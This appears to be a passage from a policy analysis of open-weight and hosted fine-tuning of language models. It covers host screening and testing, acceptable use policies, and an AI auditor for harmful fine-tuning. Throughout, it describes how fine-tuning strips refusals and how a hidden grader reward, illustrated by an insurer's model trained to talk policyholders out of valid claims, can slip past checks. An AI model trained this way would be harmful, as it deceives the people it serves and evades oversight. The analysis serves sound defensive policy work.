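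Downloadable weights don't always come with permission to test them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles against good-faith safety research. An auditor who has a copy of the weights can keep testing despite a developer's objections, but may face some legal risk.

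### Concentration of power

Customers of a managed service learn to prepare data and write graders, while the host's staff learn how the training itself works and how it goes wrong. If most fine-tuning happens this way, most people competent to audit it will work for the companies being audited. Thinking Machines warns that this would leave everyone else less able to govern the technology. Ai2 similarly argues that universities and small laboratories can't rebuild models and datasets from scratch, so without open ones a few companies would decide which research questions the field pursues.

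Concentration could also make individual failures worse. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla signed, describes a small number of closed models as single points of failure that can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. Brookings adds that a handful of dominant providers could capture the regulators meant to supervise them.

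More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August 2026. Some have a commercial interest in open weights, including Nvidia, which sells chips, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, which sell hosting for open-weight models. OpenAI and Google also signed. Anthropic did not, though it agreed in a reply that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. It disputed the letter's safety claims, saying it was at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders.

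Open weights also spread the use of models more widely than the ability to make them. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Large models are also expensive to inspect. One with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, which puts a full examination beyond many of the universities expected to carry it out. Still, no developer can switch off a copy that an auditor already holds, and the cost of inspecting a small model like the insurer's is modest.

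### US policy since 2024

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave open weights qualified support in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It said they reduce a few large developers' control of the market and let users keep their data to themselves. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Meanwhile, it recommended that the government monitor the risks and, if appropriate, require audits and disclosures from developers of powerful models, open or closed. The agency acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

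The US government has since increased its support for open models. The 2025 AI Action Plan treats open-weight models as strategic assets, according to OpenMined, and a June 2026 executive order set up a nominally voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House decided in August to exempt open models from that review. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the exemption covers American open-weight models, which could still face review if their abilities jump.

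The support has limits. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves out open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). The August exemption matters more for auditing, because the review covers closed models, and developers and any outsiders who volunteer are left to test American open-weight ones.

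### Inspectable software and disclosed runs

The weakest premise in the case for open tools is that public code makes training public. Anyone can read TRL's source code, but the code doesn't show what the insurer did with it. A training run is disclosed only when the developer has shown somebody the run's data, settings, reward, logs and checkpoints.

Even efforts to measure transparency can leave a gap between the code developers release and the code they use. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their language models, includes an indicator that credits them for releasing code that lets outsiders train and run the model, though this code "does not need to match the code used internally". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that checks content against a written policy, has a similar limit. Hugging Face welcomed its release but observed that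 OpenAI had kept private the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. Developers can therefore inspect the tool without learning how OpenAI applies it.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't disclose how it was trained. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small language model, says that undisclosed training data makes it hard to audit whether test questions leaked into training. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities could study this problem in Ai2's Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published the data and intermediate checkpoints. They showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

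A few developers now disclose nearly everything. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released its training data, code and a checkpoint for each later stage of training, so that readers can retrace the whole process. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does much the same and includes the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages. With such records an outsider can look for the stage at which an unwanted behaviour first appeared. (Proving that the published records match what the developer really ran is a separate technical problem.)

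But these are research projects, released so that other people can study them. The insurer has no reason to invite such study, and it probably couldn't publish its policyholders' questions even if it wanted to. Someone at the firm who wanted to hide the discouragement bonus could do so more easily with TRL on the company's own machines than with OpenAI's service.

### Harm that nobody hears about

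No one is notified when somebody uses an open framework for harm. Although NTIA supports openness, it accepted that developers who publish weights can no longer see what users do with them. The signatories of the open letter also conceded that modified versions are hard to trace.

In their 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues value open weights for the independent research they allow, but count the lack of information about how far models spread and what people do with them among the main obstacles to managing the risks. People downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, but researchers can't tell from a download count whether a user is a hospital or a fraudster. Without that information, they struggle to weigh benefits against harms or to see where anyone could usefully intervene.

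Developers' own reports provide little of this information. The same paper examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, one reported tests of what happens after deliberate tampering, and none discussed ways to trace later copies. Developers may have done more than they documented. After OpenAI published its tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* remarks that outsiders had only the companies' word that these releases were safe.

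Outsiders do catch misuse when the results are public. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face's site and found that seven would readily undress a clothed woman in a photograph, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The watchdog could test the tools only because their makers had put them on public pages instead of keeping them on their own computers.

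The Apertus project has a partial remedy. Anyone who downloads its finished models must first agree to an acceptable use policy, which gives the project a record of the agreement and a way to send updates. But an insurer could agree to the policy, download the model and add its discouragement bonus without the project finding out.

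## The case for one standard for both, and for limiting who may fine-tune

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the distinction between closed and open models matters much less once a company lets customers fine-tune its closed model. Supporters of hosting and of open tools both put a lot of weight on that distinction. If the brief is right, a law that sets different duties for closed and open models bases those duties on the wrong property.

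### How fine-tuning narrows the gap

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI has argued that such guardrails help keep its models from being high-risk. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune models or had announced plans to. Customers who fine-tune a closed model never see its weights, but they still change them, and this can also change the refusals the model has learned. Researchers had found that fine-tuning could remove many safeguards from a closed OpenAI model as easily and cheaply as from an open Meta one, and that even harmless training data could weaken them. They also thought that no known countermeasure was guaranteed to prevent this on either kind of platform. Their brief concluded that closed models with a fine-tuning service are "much closer" to open ones in risk.

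One reply is that a host, unlike a company that has published its weights, can still log, filter and suspend use however much a customer changes the model. A host can also stop a fine-tuning job partway through. Microsoft already pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs automatically when the bill reaches $5,000, though only for cost reasons, and the customer may then resume the job.

Hosts can even withdraw every fine-tuned version of a model at once. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, *Deprecations*, gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and all its fine-tuned versions. Anyone with a copy of Llama-2-Chat or one of its fine-tuned versions can keep running it.

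This reply weakens the brief's conclusion without refuting it. Logs and suspensions help only if the host recognises misuse, and the researchers found that screening training data for openly harmful content was not enough on its own. But they tested what fine-tuning does to a model and did not measure how often a host would notice misuse once the model was in use, so their results can't show how much of the gap remains.

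This evidence only partly covers the insurer's discouragement bonus, which adds a bad behavior and may leave all of the model's refusals intact. The more general point still applies, because the insurer can train this behavior into an open or closed model.

### Equal duties, and who could carry them out

The brief recommends that policymakers focus more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, and less on whether a model is open or closed. A rule based on this recommendation might require the insurer to keep its grader, test the finished model for misleading advice before using it, and report serious complaints. These duties make as much sense for a model trained at OpenAI as for one trained on the insurer's own machines, because a policyholder who wrongly gives up a claim loses the same money either way.

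Duties on the companies that supply the models are harder to equalise. OpenAI can obey a rule requiring every supplier to cut off abusive customers, but Meta can't obey it for a Llama model that people have already downloaded. Applied strictly, the rule would amount to a ban on open weights. If lawmakers dropped it to treat open and proprietary suppliers alike, they would give up a control that hosts have. The NTIA's 2024 recommendation avoids this problem because it relies on audits and disclosures, which both kinds of developer can provide.

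Even a duty that applies equally to every customer is harder to enforce against those that train in-house, because a regulator can get the grader without the insurer's help only from a managed service. Applying the same rule to both could therefore give a firm with something to hide a reason to train in-house.

US policy currently exempts American open-weight models from the White House's review before release, which is the kind of distinction the brief advises against. If fine-tuning a closed model carries much of the same risk as publishing its weights, openness alone is a poor reason for the exemption.

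Regulators could instead ask how capable a model is and how much its users can change it. This would distinguish between closed models that no outsider can fine-tune, closed models that any paying customer can fine-tune, and models with published weights. Regulators would then decide how strictly to treat a closed model with a fine-tuning service based on how good its host's checks are.

### Limiting fine-tuning of the strongest models

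The brief's reasoning can also support a tighter policy than the one it recommends. If a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to publish, and fine-tuning makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one, the developer should hesitate to sell fine-tuning of that model to anyone who can pay. Thinking Machines Lab's plan for staged release includes hosted fine-tuning as one of the steps before publication. By the brief's reasoning, that step already introduces much of the risk.

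One answer is to let only approved customers fine-tune the strongest models. The advantage over screening data is that the host can ask who the customer is and what the model is for before training begins, rather than having to spot a harmful example among thousands of ordinary ones. A customer whose identity the host has checked also has more to lose from misuse.

But approval does little to prevent accidents. Harmless data can weaken safeguards, so a reputable hospital could damage a model without meaning to. Approval might not stop the insurer either, since it is a real company with a plausible reason to want a model that answers questions about policies. The host would still need to test the finished model.

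Restricting access can also exclude small firms and independent researchers, who are less likely to have an account manager to vouch for them, and outside auditors, who sometimes use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities. If a host doesn't publish its criteria, rejected customers can't tell whether it turned them down for safety reasons or because they were too small to be worth serving. Supporters of open tools would see this as another case of a few companies deciding who gets to adapt the technology.

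### What OpenAI closed, and why

Access to fine-tuning on leading closed models has narrowed a great deal since the brief appeared. The biggest change is at OpenAI, which is closing its self-serve platform in steps. OpenAI announced the final date below in October 2026.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new jobs |
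| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and its fine-tuned version |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs end for the remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with all models fine-tuned from them |

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have eight days to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but everyone else will lose access to their models, so an auditor could not test them in February.

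Reinforcement fine-tuning ended earlier. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists o4-mini as the only model that supports it, so the insurer's job has been impossible to run at OpenAI since the October shutdown. The guide lists no GPT-5 model for any kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI was already keeping its newer models off the self-serve platform before it began to close the platform.

OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company wrote that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that prompting, which means putting instructions and examples in the request itself, is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. Two customers speculated about other reasons. One, in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve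 fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and the other, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of GPUs.

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. OpenAI cites no such concern for these models, and the short notice is weak evidence that it had one.

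OpenAI withdrew fine-tuning because it saw less need for it, so it could bring it back if customers wanted it again. A company that withdrew fine-tuning because it considered the risk too high would have a reason to wait until better safeguards existed.

### Who can still fine-tune a leading closed model

Microsoft comes closest to the policy of approved access. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had moved from preview to "gated" general availability, so customers must request access through the model catalogue and be approved. A separate Microsoft guide directs interested customers to their account team. The announcement gives no criteria for approval. It mentions compliance guarantees and service commitments for businesses, so the approval requirement may have as much to do with capacity or support as with misuse.

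GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI will retire it from its own interface on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. Microsoft required no special approval to fine-tune older OpenAI models. A May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as generally available.

Anthropic has no standard fine-tuning service for its current models. It says the Claude interface "does not currently offer fine-tuning", but that interested customers can ask their contact at the company. Its *Service Specific Terms* also cover fine-tuning services that it "may offer". Some customers may therefore have private arrangements, and outsiders cannot know who they are or what conditions apply.

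Customers used to be able to fine-tune one small Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running its own and other companies' models. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed place to do it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model became "legacy" on 10 March 2026 in the one region where customers could fine-tune it, and Amazon doesn't accept new fine-tuning jobs on legacy models. Amazon removed the model from that region in September. Sawers still listed the option in May 2026, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still does.

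Google seems more open. Sawers's article reports that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI platform in May 2026, but it doesn't specify which versions, so the newest models may not be included. Amazon offers fine-tuning of several of its own closed Nova models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for one of them, Nova 2 Lite, and invited customers to start from the ordinary Bedrock console.

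Ordinary customers can still fine-tune some closed models, but none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's latest. A policy of limiting access to the strongest models would produce roughly the same result, although OpenAI set its limits for commercial reasons and Microsoft and Anthropic haven't explained theirs.

### Where the customers go

How the closures affect oversight depends on what customers do next. Some will follow OpenAI's advice and switch to prompting, which would probably improve oversight. The insurer, for example, would send the policy wording and its instructions to an unmodified model with each question. Anyone who still wanted to discourage claims would have to put that instruction in the prompt, so the host would receive it every time. The model would also keep its original refusals and might decline to mislead a policyholder.

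Other customers will look for another host, and Microsoft was recruiting them even before OpenAI announced the closure. In February 2026 Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers and invited others to bring their training data over, using their existing OpenAI code. It said hundreds of customers had already put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. Customers who move to Microsoft stay on a managed service with closed weights, so the host still holds their data and can withdraw the model.

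Managed services for open-weight models are growing too. Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, Llama, Ministral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in preview. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced the extension of Amazon's hosted service to gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. If the insurer moved to such a service, the host could still screen the insurer's data and monitor the finished model for as long as it ran there. But refusing the job would achieve less, because the insurer could download the same original model and train it elsewhere. The host would no longer receive the grader if the insurer used Tinker, and there would be no host if the insurer trained the model on its own machines.

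Some of the heaviest users of fine-tuning already train on their own hardware. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, quoted by Sawers, sees a split between a few firms that train models continuously on their own GPU clusters and a majority that has stopped changing weights and works on prompts and tools instead. If Voss is right, hosts are becoming able to see more of what most customers do but are losing all sight of the few firms that train the most.

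Customers who leave OpenAI do not necessarily settle for a weaker model. OpenAI let them fine-tune models from 2024 and 2025, and a recent open-weight model may well be more capable. Closing the self-serve platform therefore limits who can change OpenAI's models but does little to limit who can change a strong model. Prompting is a poor substitute for fine-tuning for customers who want to remove a model's refusals, because it doesn't change the weights. Those customers have the most reason to move to open weights and to avoid any host that might look at their data.

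## What hosted services check and what their terms allow

Customers who stay with a host accept the checks it chooses to run, which differ greatly between hosts. A host can vet people when they sign up, screen the data before training, test the model afterwards and monitor how people use it. The table compares what four companies have published about each step. "None described" means the company's documents on the subject mention no such check, though the company may run one.

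| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Tinker | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start | Existing fine-tuning customers | Any Azure customer, except for restricted models | Anyone, since December 2025 | AWS customers, subject to each model maker's terms |
| Before training | Automated screening of training and test files | Automated screening in four harm categories | No routine screening described; the company may review data | None described |
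| After training | Test in 13 categories; OpenAI blocks models that fail | Simulated conversations in four categories; Microsoft blocks models that fail | None described | None described |
| In use | Abuse logs, normally for 30 days | Automated monitoring, with human review of some flagged material | The company may review prompts and answers on its platform | Automated detection; stored traffic for some models |

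### Who can sign up

During Tinker's private beta, Thinking Machines Lab approved applicants from a waitlist. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* suggested that this vetting could help stop people from using the service to make "nefarious AI models". But a waitlist can also ration scarce GPUs, and the company dropped it after about ten weeks.

Thinking Machines Lab used to approve customers from a waitlist, but its service terms of January 2026 describe no check before a customer's first training job. Customers must give accurate account details, must not hide their identity, and confirm by accepting the terms that they are not on a sanctions list. If the company notices that a customer has broken these rules, it can suspend that customer.

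Any Azure customer can use most of the models Microsoft sells without a registration form, but Microsoft requires one for restricted models and for customers who want weaker controls. Any customer can change how severe content must be before the filter on a running model blocks it. Customers need approval to turn the filter off, even partly, or to change how Microsoft monitors for abuse. Microsoft says that only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. A small firm would probably have to keep the standard monitoring that a large one could ask to reduce.

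On Bedrock, the rules also depend on who made the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* attaches Alibaba's licences to the Qwen models and Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. A Bedrock customer may therefore have to answer Anthropic's questions, even though the customer's account is with AWS and AWS runs the machines.

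Apart from OpenAI's closure to new users, none of this would keep the insurer out.

### Screening the training data

OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files. Screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the files, and takes longer for large files. A training file for reinforcement fine-tuning can hold 50,000 examples, so a person could hardly read every file before training.

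OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't mention an equivalent check on the grader. The insurer's two thousand questions would be screened, but the line that rewards discouraging answers would arrive separately, in the job request. OpenAI may check graders without saying so. If it doesn't, the most revealing part of the job would be stored on its servers without going through any automated check.

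Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check on training data for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. The check looks for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. A more recent Microsoft statement on data and privacy, last revised in October 2025, still describes the test of the finished model but not the check on training data, so customers can't tell from it whether Microsoft screens the training data for every newer model.

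Microsoft's categories describe harmful text, and the insurer's data may contain none. If the firm used supervised fine-tuning and wrote the discouraging answers itself, the file would hold two thousand polite replies about leaks and storm damage. A reviewer would find the problem only by checking the replies against the policy wording and noticing that the mistakes all saved the insurer money.

Amazon's published material describes less checking. AWS's *Model customization access and security* explains that Bedrock reads training data from the customer's own storage, with permissions the customer grants, so AWS's software has the access it would need to screen the data. But *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers how customers use models, and mentions neither screening training files nor testing the fine-tuned model. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review a customer's data, by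 software or by hand, but describes no routine screening either.

### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from use if too many examples fail in any category. The customer gets a message naming the failed categories and can look up the results in the job's record. OpenAI suggests using the results to decide what to add to the training data before trying again.

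Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model by simulating conversations with it, the same way it tests the original models. The test covers the same four categories as the data check, and Microsoft won't let the customer deploy a model that produces harmful content too often. The thresholds are fixed, so a customer with a looser filter on its deployed models still has to pass the standard test.

Eight of OpenAI's 13 categories fall roughly within Microsoft's four, because OpenAI divides the same subjects more finely. For instance, it counts hate and threatening hate separately, and splits self-harm and sexual content into two categories each. The other five cover illicit acts, propaganda, two levels of sensitive data, and "advice or guidance that violates our policies".

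That last category comes closest to the insurer's case, though a test without questions about insurance claims would still miss the problem. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well, because its tests may not cover their particular use.

Neither company gives the thresholds in its description of its test. The companies have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a customer who knew them could train a model to pass, but they have less reason to hide the thresholds. Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether a model that passes gives harmful answers to one test question in a thousand or one in ten.

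If a customer pauses a fine-tuning job at OpenAI, the saved model still goes through the usual safety screening before anyone can use it. Microsoft does the same for the OpenAI models it fine-tunes, and doesn't support pausing for other models.

Microsoft also offers customers a tool for testing their own applications. According to Microsoft, one version of GPT-4o writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and another labels each answer's risk from very low to high. These tests could help a hospital check whether fine-tuning had damaged its model, but an insurer that had added the bonus on purpose would have little reason to run them or share the results.

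Tinker has no obvious point at which to withhold a model, because customers can use the model throughout training. Thinking Machines Lab could still test models before customers download them, but its terms don't describe such a requirement.

### Jobs that fail without a clear reason

Some developers whose jobs failed these checks have complained on OpenAI's and Microsoft's public forums. In the OpenAI thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer tried to train GPT-4.1 mini and several related models on a file that OpenAI had accepted for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. OpenAI told the developer that the file either had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or was an attempt to create outputs that violated them. OpenAI didn't specify which reason applied or identify any offending examples.

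The developer had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model, which scores text from 0 to 1 in each harm category. It flagged nothing, even at a very strict cut-off of 0.001. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported the same mismatch on Microsoft's service, where a file for GPT-4o failed the check for violence. A file that passes the public model can evidently still fail a host's private check.

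Microsoft's error messages were more useful. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quoted one that counted 70 violations for violence and had a place for the line numbers of some of them. Ayala's organisation was training a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, and said it needed the flagged examples. It already had permission to modify its content filters and asked whether that could extend to training. Nobody has posted an answer, but Microsoft's description of its fixed thresholds suggests that it could not. A company training a model to recognise violent threats could have the same problem, because it needs examples of threats.

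Other complaints concern the test after training. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and the new model failed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying, but didn't explain what had gone wrong.

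The reply about an update suggests that the fault was OpenAI's in this case, though chance might explain a few reversals like this. Microsoft warns that two jobs with the same data, settings and random seed can occasionally produce different models, so a model close to a threshold might pass one time and fail the next.

Several developers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* had jobs fail because of errors in a test called "refusals_v3", one of them while training on data unrelated to the test's categories. The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that training produced a model after 47 minutes, and OpenAI's system then began testing it against the usage policies. The test hit an internal error, and the whole job failed after the third attempt.

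That is frustrating for the customer, but safer than releasing an untested model. The "v3" in the name looks like a version number. If OpenAI told customers which version of the test it ran on each model and when the test changed, they could tell a stricter test from a worse model without OpenAI revealing any questions.

These individual reports can't show how often hosts reject harmless data, because people whose jobs pass rarely post about it and outsiders can't inspect the rejected files to see whether they were harmless. The reports are better evidence of how little some customers learn after a rejection. A host has some reason to be vague, since a precise explanation could help someone edit a harmful dataset until it passed. But a developer with a harmless dataset may then have to rely on trial and error.

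### Monitoring a model in use

If the insurer's model passes, the host can still watch how people use it. Microsoft filters prompts and answers as they come in and separately looks for patterns that suggest repeated abuse. According to Microsoft's description of abuse monitoring, its classifiers look for categories of harmful text or images and give each a severity level. When the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Other AI models review the sample by default, and Microsoft employees step in where necessary.

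Microsoft lets those employees open only material that its system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They look up individual requests by number and need a manager's approval for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

Large customers can ask Microsoft to stop storing their prompts and answers for human review. If Microsoft approves, automated review may still continue. A customer can confirm the change by checking that "ContentLogging" is set to "false" in its account. If automated review later finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft would base that decision on automated findings, since it would have no stored conversations for a person to read.

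Amazon's monitoring varies by model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS normally stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review traffic that classifiers flag. Customers eligible for a special programme are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only flagged traffic. It exempts four of OpenAI's open-weight models by name, including gpt-oss-120b, and lists no such storage for its own Nova models.

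The closest monitoring Amazon describes applies to models that ordinary customers can't fine-tune. This makes sense if the main worry is what the most capable models can do, but it does less to address harmful fine-tuning, where the risk comes from a customer's changes to a model, including a weaker one.

AWS doesn't share the stored prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. Anthropic's terms let it question a Bedrock customer it suspects of breaking its usage policy, but it couldn't check the customer's replies against AWS's records. When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for an explanation and can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. An insurer asked about its model could truthfully say that the model explains policy wording to policyholders.

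### Acceptable use policies and their enforcement

Tinker's acceptable use policy forbids fraudulent and deceptive uses, as well as anything else that Thinking Machines Lab considers harmful "in our sole discretion". The discouragement bonus would probably fall under one of these. The policy also forbids uploading legally protected data, such as health and financial information. The insurer might therefore break the rules by training on real policyholders' questions, before anyone noticed the bonus. A strict reading of the same rule would also stop a hospital from training on patient notes.

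Thinking Machines Lab can immediately suspend a customer for breaking the policy. When an account closes for other reasons, the company tries to keep the customer's data and downloadable weights available for 30 days, but it makes no such promise to customers it terminates for a breach. An insurer that kept the only copy of its weights on Tinker could therefore lose them. Disputes go to confidential arbitration, so the public would learn little about how the company applies its rules.

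The published terms may not apply to every customer. If a large customer signs an enterprise agreement with Thinking Machines Lab, that agreement overrides the standard terms wherever the two conflict. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* warns that private contracts like these can mislead regulators and the public, who see only the published policy and may assume it governs every customer.

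In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab added rules that also apply outside its platform. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is dated the day Axios reported Inkling's release. Anyone who downloads or uses the company's weights, or a modified version of them, agrees to the policy, whether they run the model on Tinker or on their own computer. Businesses that build products on the weights are also responsible for their users' compliance.

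The policy is much more specific than Tinker's. It bans systems that use "manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, which fairly describes a model that talks policyholders out of valid claims. It bans automated insurance decisions that affect a person's rights, though the insurer could argue that its model only answers questions. It also prohibits attempts to remove the model's safeguards for a banned purpose, which covers deliberate harmful fine-tuning but not a customer who weakens a safeguard by accident.

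The policy gives an address for reporting incidents but sets out no inspections, penalties or procedure for investigating a report. If the insurer fine-tuned Inkling on Tinker, the company could at least look at the training data and suspend the account. If the insurer used its own machines, then to learn of a violation the company would depend on a report from someone inside the firm or from a policyholder who knew which model produced the answers. The company can also change the policy by posting a new version, but someone running an old copy of the model offline may never see it.

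It is also unclear how the policy fits with Inkling's licence. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the model is released under Apache 2.0, which Klyman gives as an example of a licence without use restrictions. Someone who gets a copy from another user might see the licence and never hear of the policy.

In Stanford's 2023 transparency index, which Klyman cites, all ten leading developers published rules on how people could use their models, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. OpenAI and Microsoft now do somewhat better for fine-tuning, since both tell customers which categories a model failed.

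Even an unenforced policy can do some good. Klyman argues that most companies aren't bad actors and may follow clear rules without anyone checking. If the bonus was one employee's idea, a lawyer at the insurer who read the ban on deceptive techniques might stop the project before release. The lawyer's review would work equally well on any platform, provided the lawyer knew what the grader rewarded.

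### Promises of confidentiality and the missing reward

Hosts promise to keep customers' data confidential but reserve the right to inspect it. Thinking Machines Lab treats customers' confidential datasets as confidential information, promises not to train its own models on them, and limits access to staff who need it for purposes consistent with the agreement. Those purposes include checking for violations, so inspection doesn't contradict the promise of confidentiality. But the terms don't require the company to tell customers when it has inspected their data, or to tell anyone else when it hasn't. Customers with trade secrets in their data therefore have to trust the company not to inspect it unnecessarily, and policyholders have to hope that the company chooses to check.

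Microsoft settles the conflict mostly in favour of confidentiality. It runs its safety tests in a private workspace for each customer, doesn't store training data for these tests, and logs only whether the customer may deploy the model. The customer can delete its training data and fine-tuned model at any time. If a policyholder complained a year later and the insurer had deleted both, Microsoft's log would show that the model had passed, but not by how much or what answers it gave.

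In reinforcement fine-tuning, a host's records may or may not include the grader, which sets the reward. Microsoft has previewed a feature that automatically evaluates the model at each checkpoint, so that customers can see how the grader is changing it. The feature is meant to help customers improve their models, but its results could also show an investigator when the model's answers began to change. A reviewer who also had the grader could find any bonus it gives for particular answers, then look for the effect in the scores.

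Tinker customers keep the grader and make most other training decisions themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised this arrangement, estimating that customers retain about 90 percent of "algorithmic control", according to VentureBeat. That control helps researchers try new methods, but it also means that the insurer could pass a thorough review of its questions and policy wording without the reviewer seeing what the training rewarded.

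Thinking Machines Lab could narrow this gap by contract, without hosting the grader itself. Its published terms don't require customers to keep their graders or produce them on request. It could add a duty to cooperate with reasonable questions, as Anthropic has in its commercial terms, and specify that it may ask for the grader. The insurer would then have to hand over a copy or risk losing its account, though it could first delete the line about discouraging claims.

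## How well a host can detect harmful fine-tuning

A duty to hand over the grader helps only if the host has a reason to ask for it. Most hosts that check for misuse start with the training file, but a dataset can be harmful even when each example in it looks harmless. The automated screening that OpenAI and Microsoft describe looks for harmful text, so it can miss such a dataset however strict the cut-off. Researchers have therefore tested stronger checks, including an AI auditor that investigates the whole fine-tuning job, monitors that read a model's internal activity, and training procedures that limit what harmful data can do.

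### An AI auditor for each job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an auditor built from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model given instructions and tools but no special training. (Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab and Carlini at Anthropic.) The auditor can read lines of the training file and put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models. In some tests it could also request a summary of the whole file, run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt that benchmark to what it found in the data, and write short programs. It can take these steps in any order, and then it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

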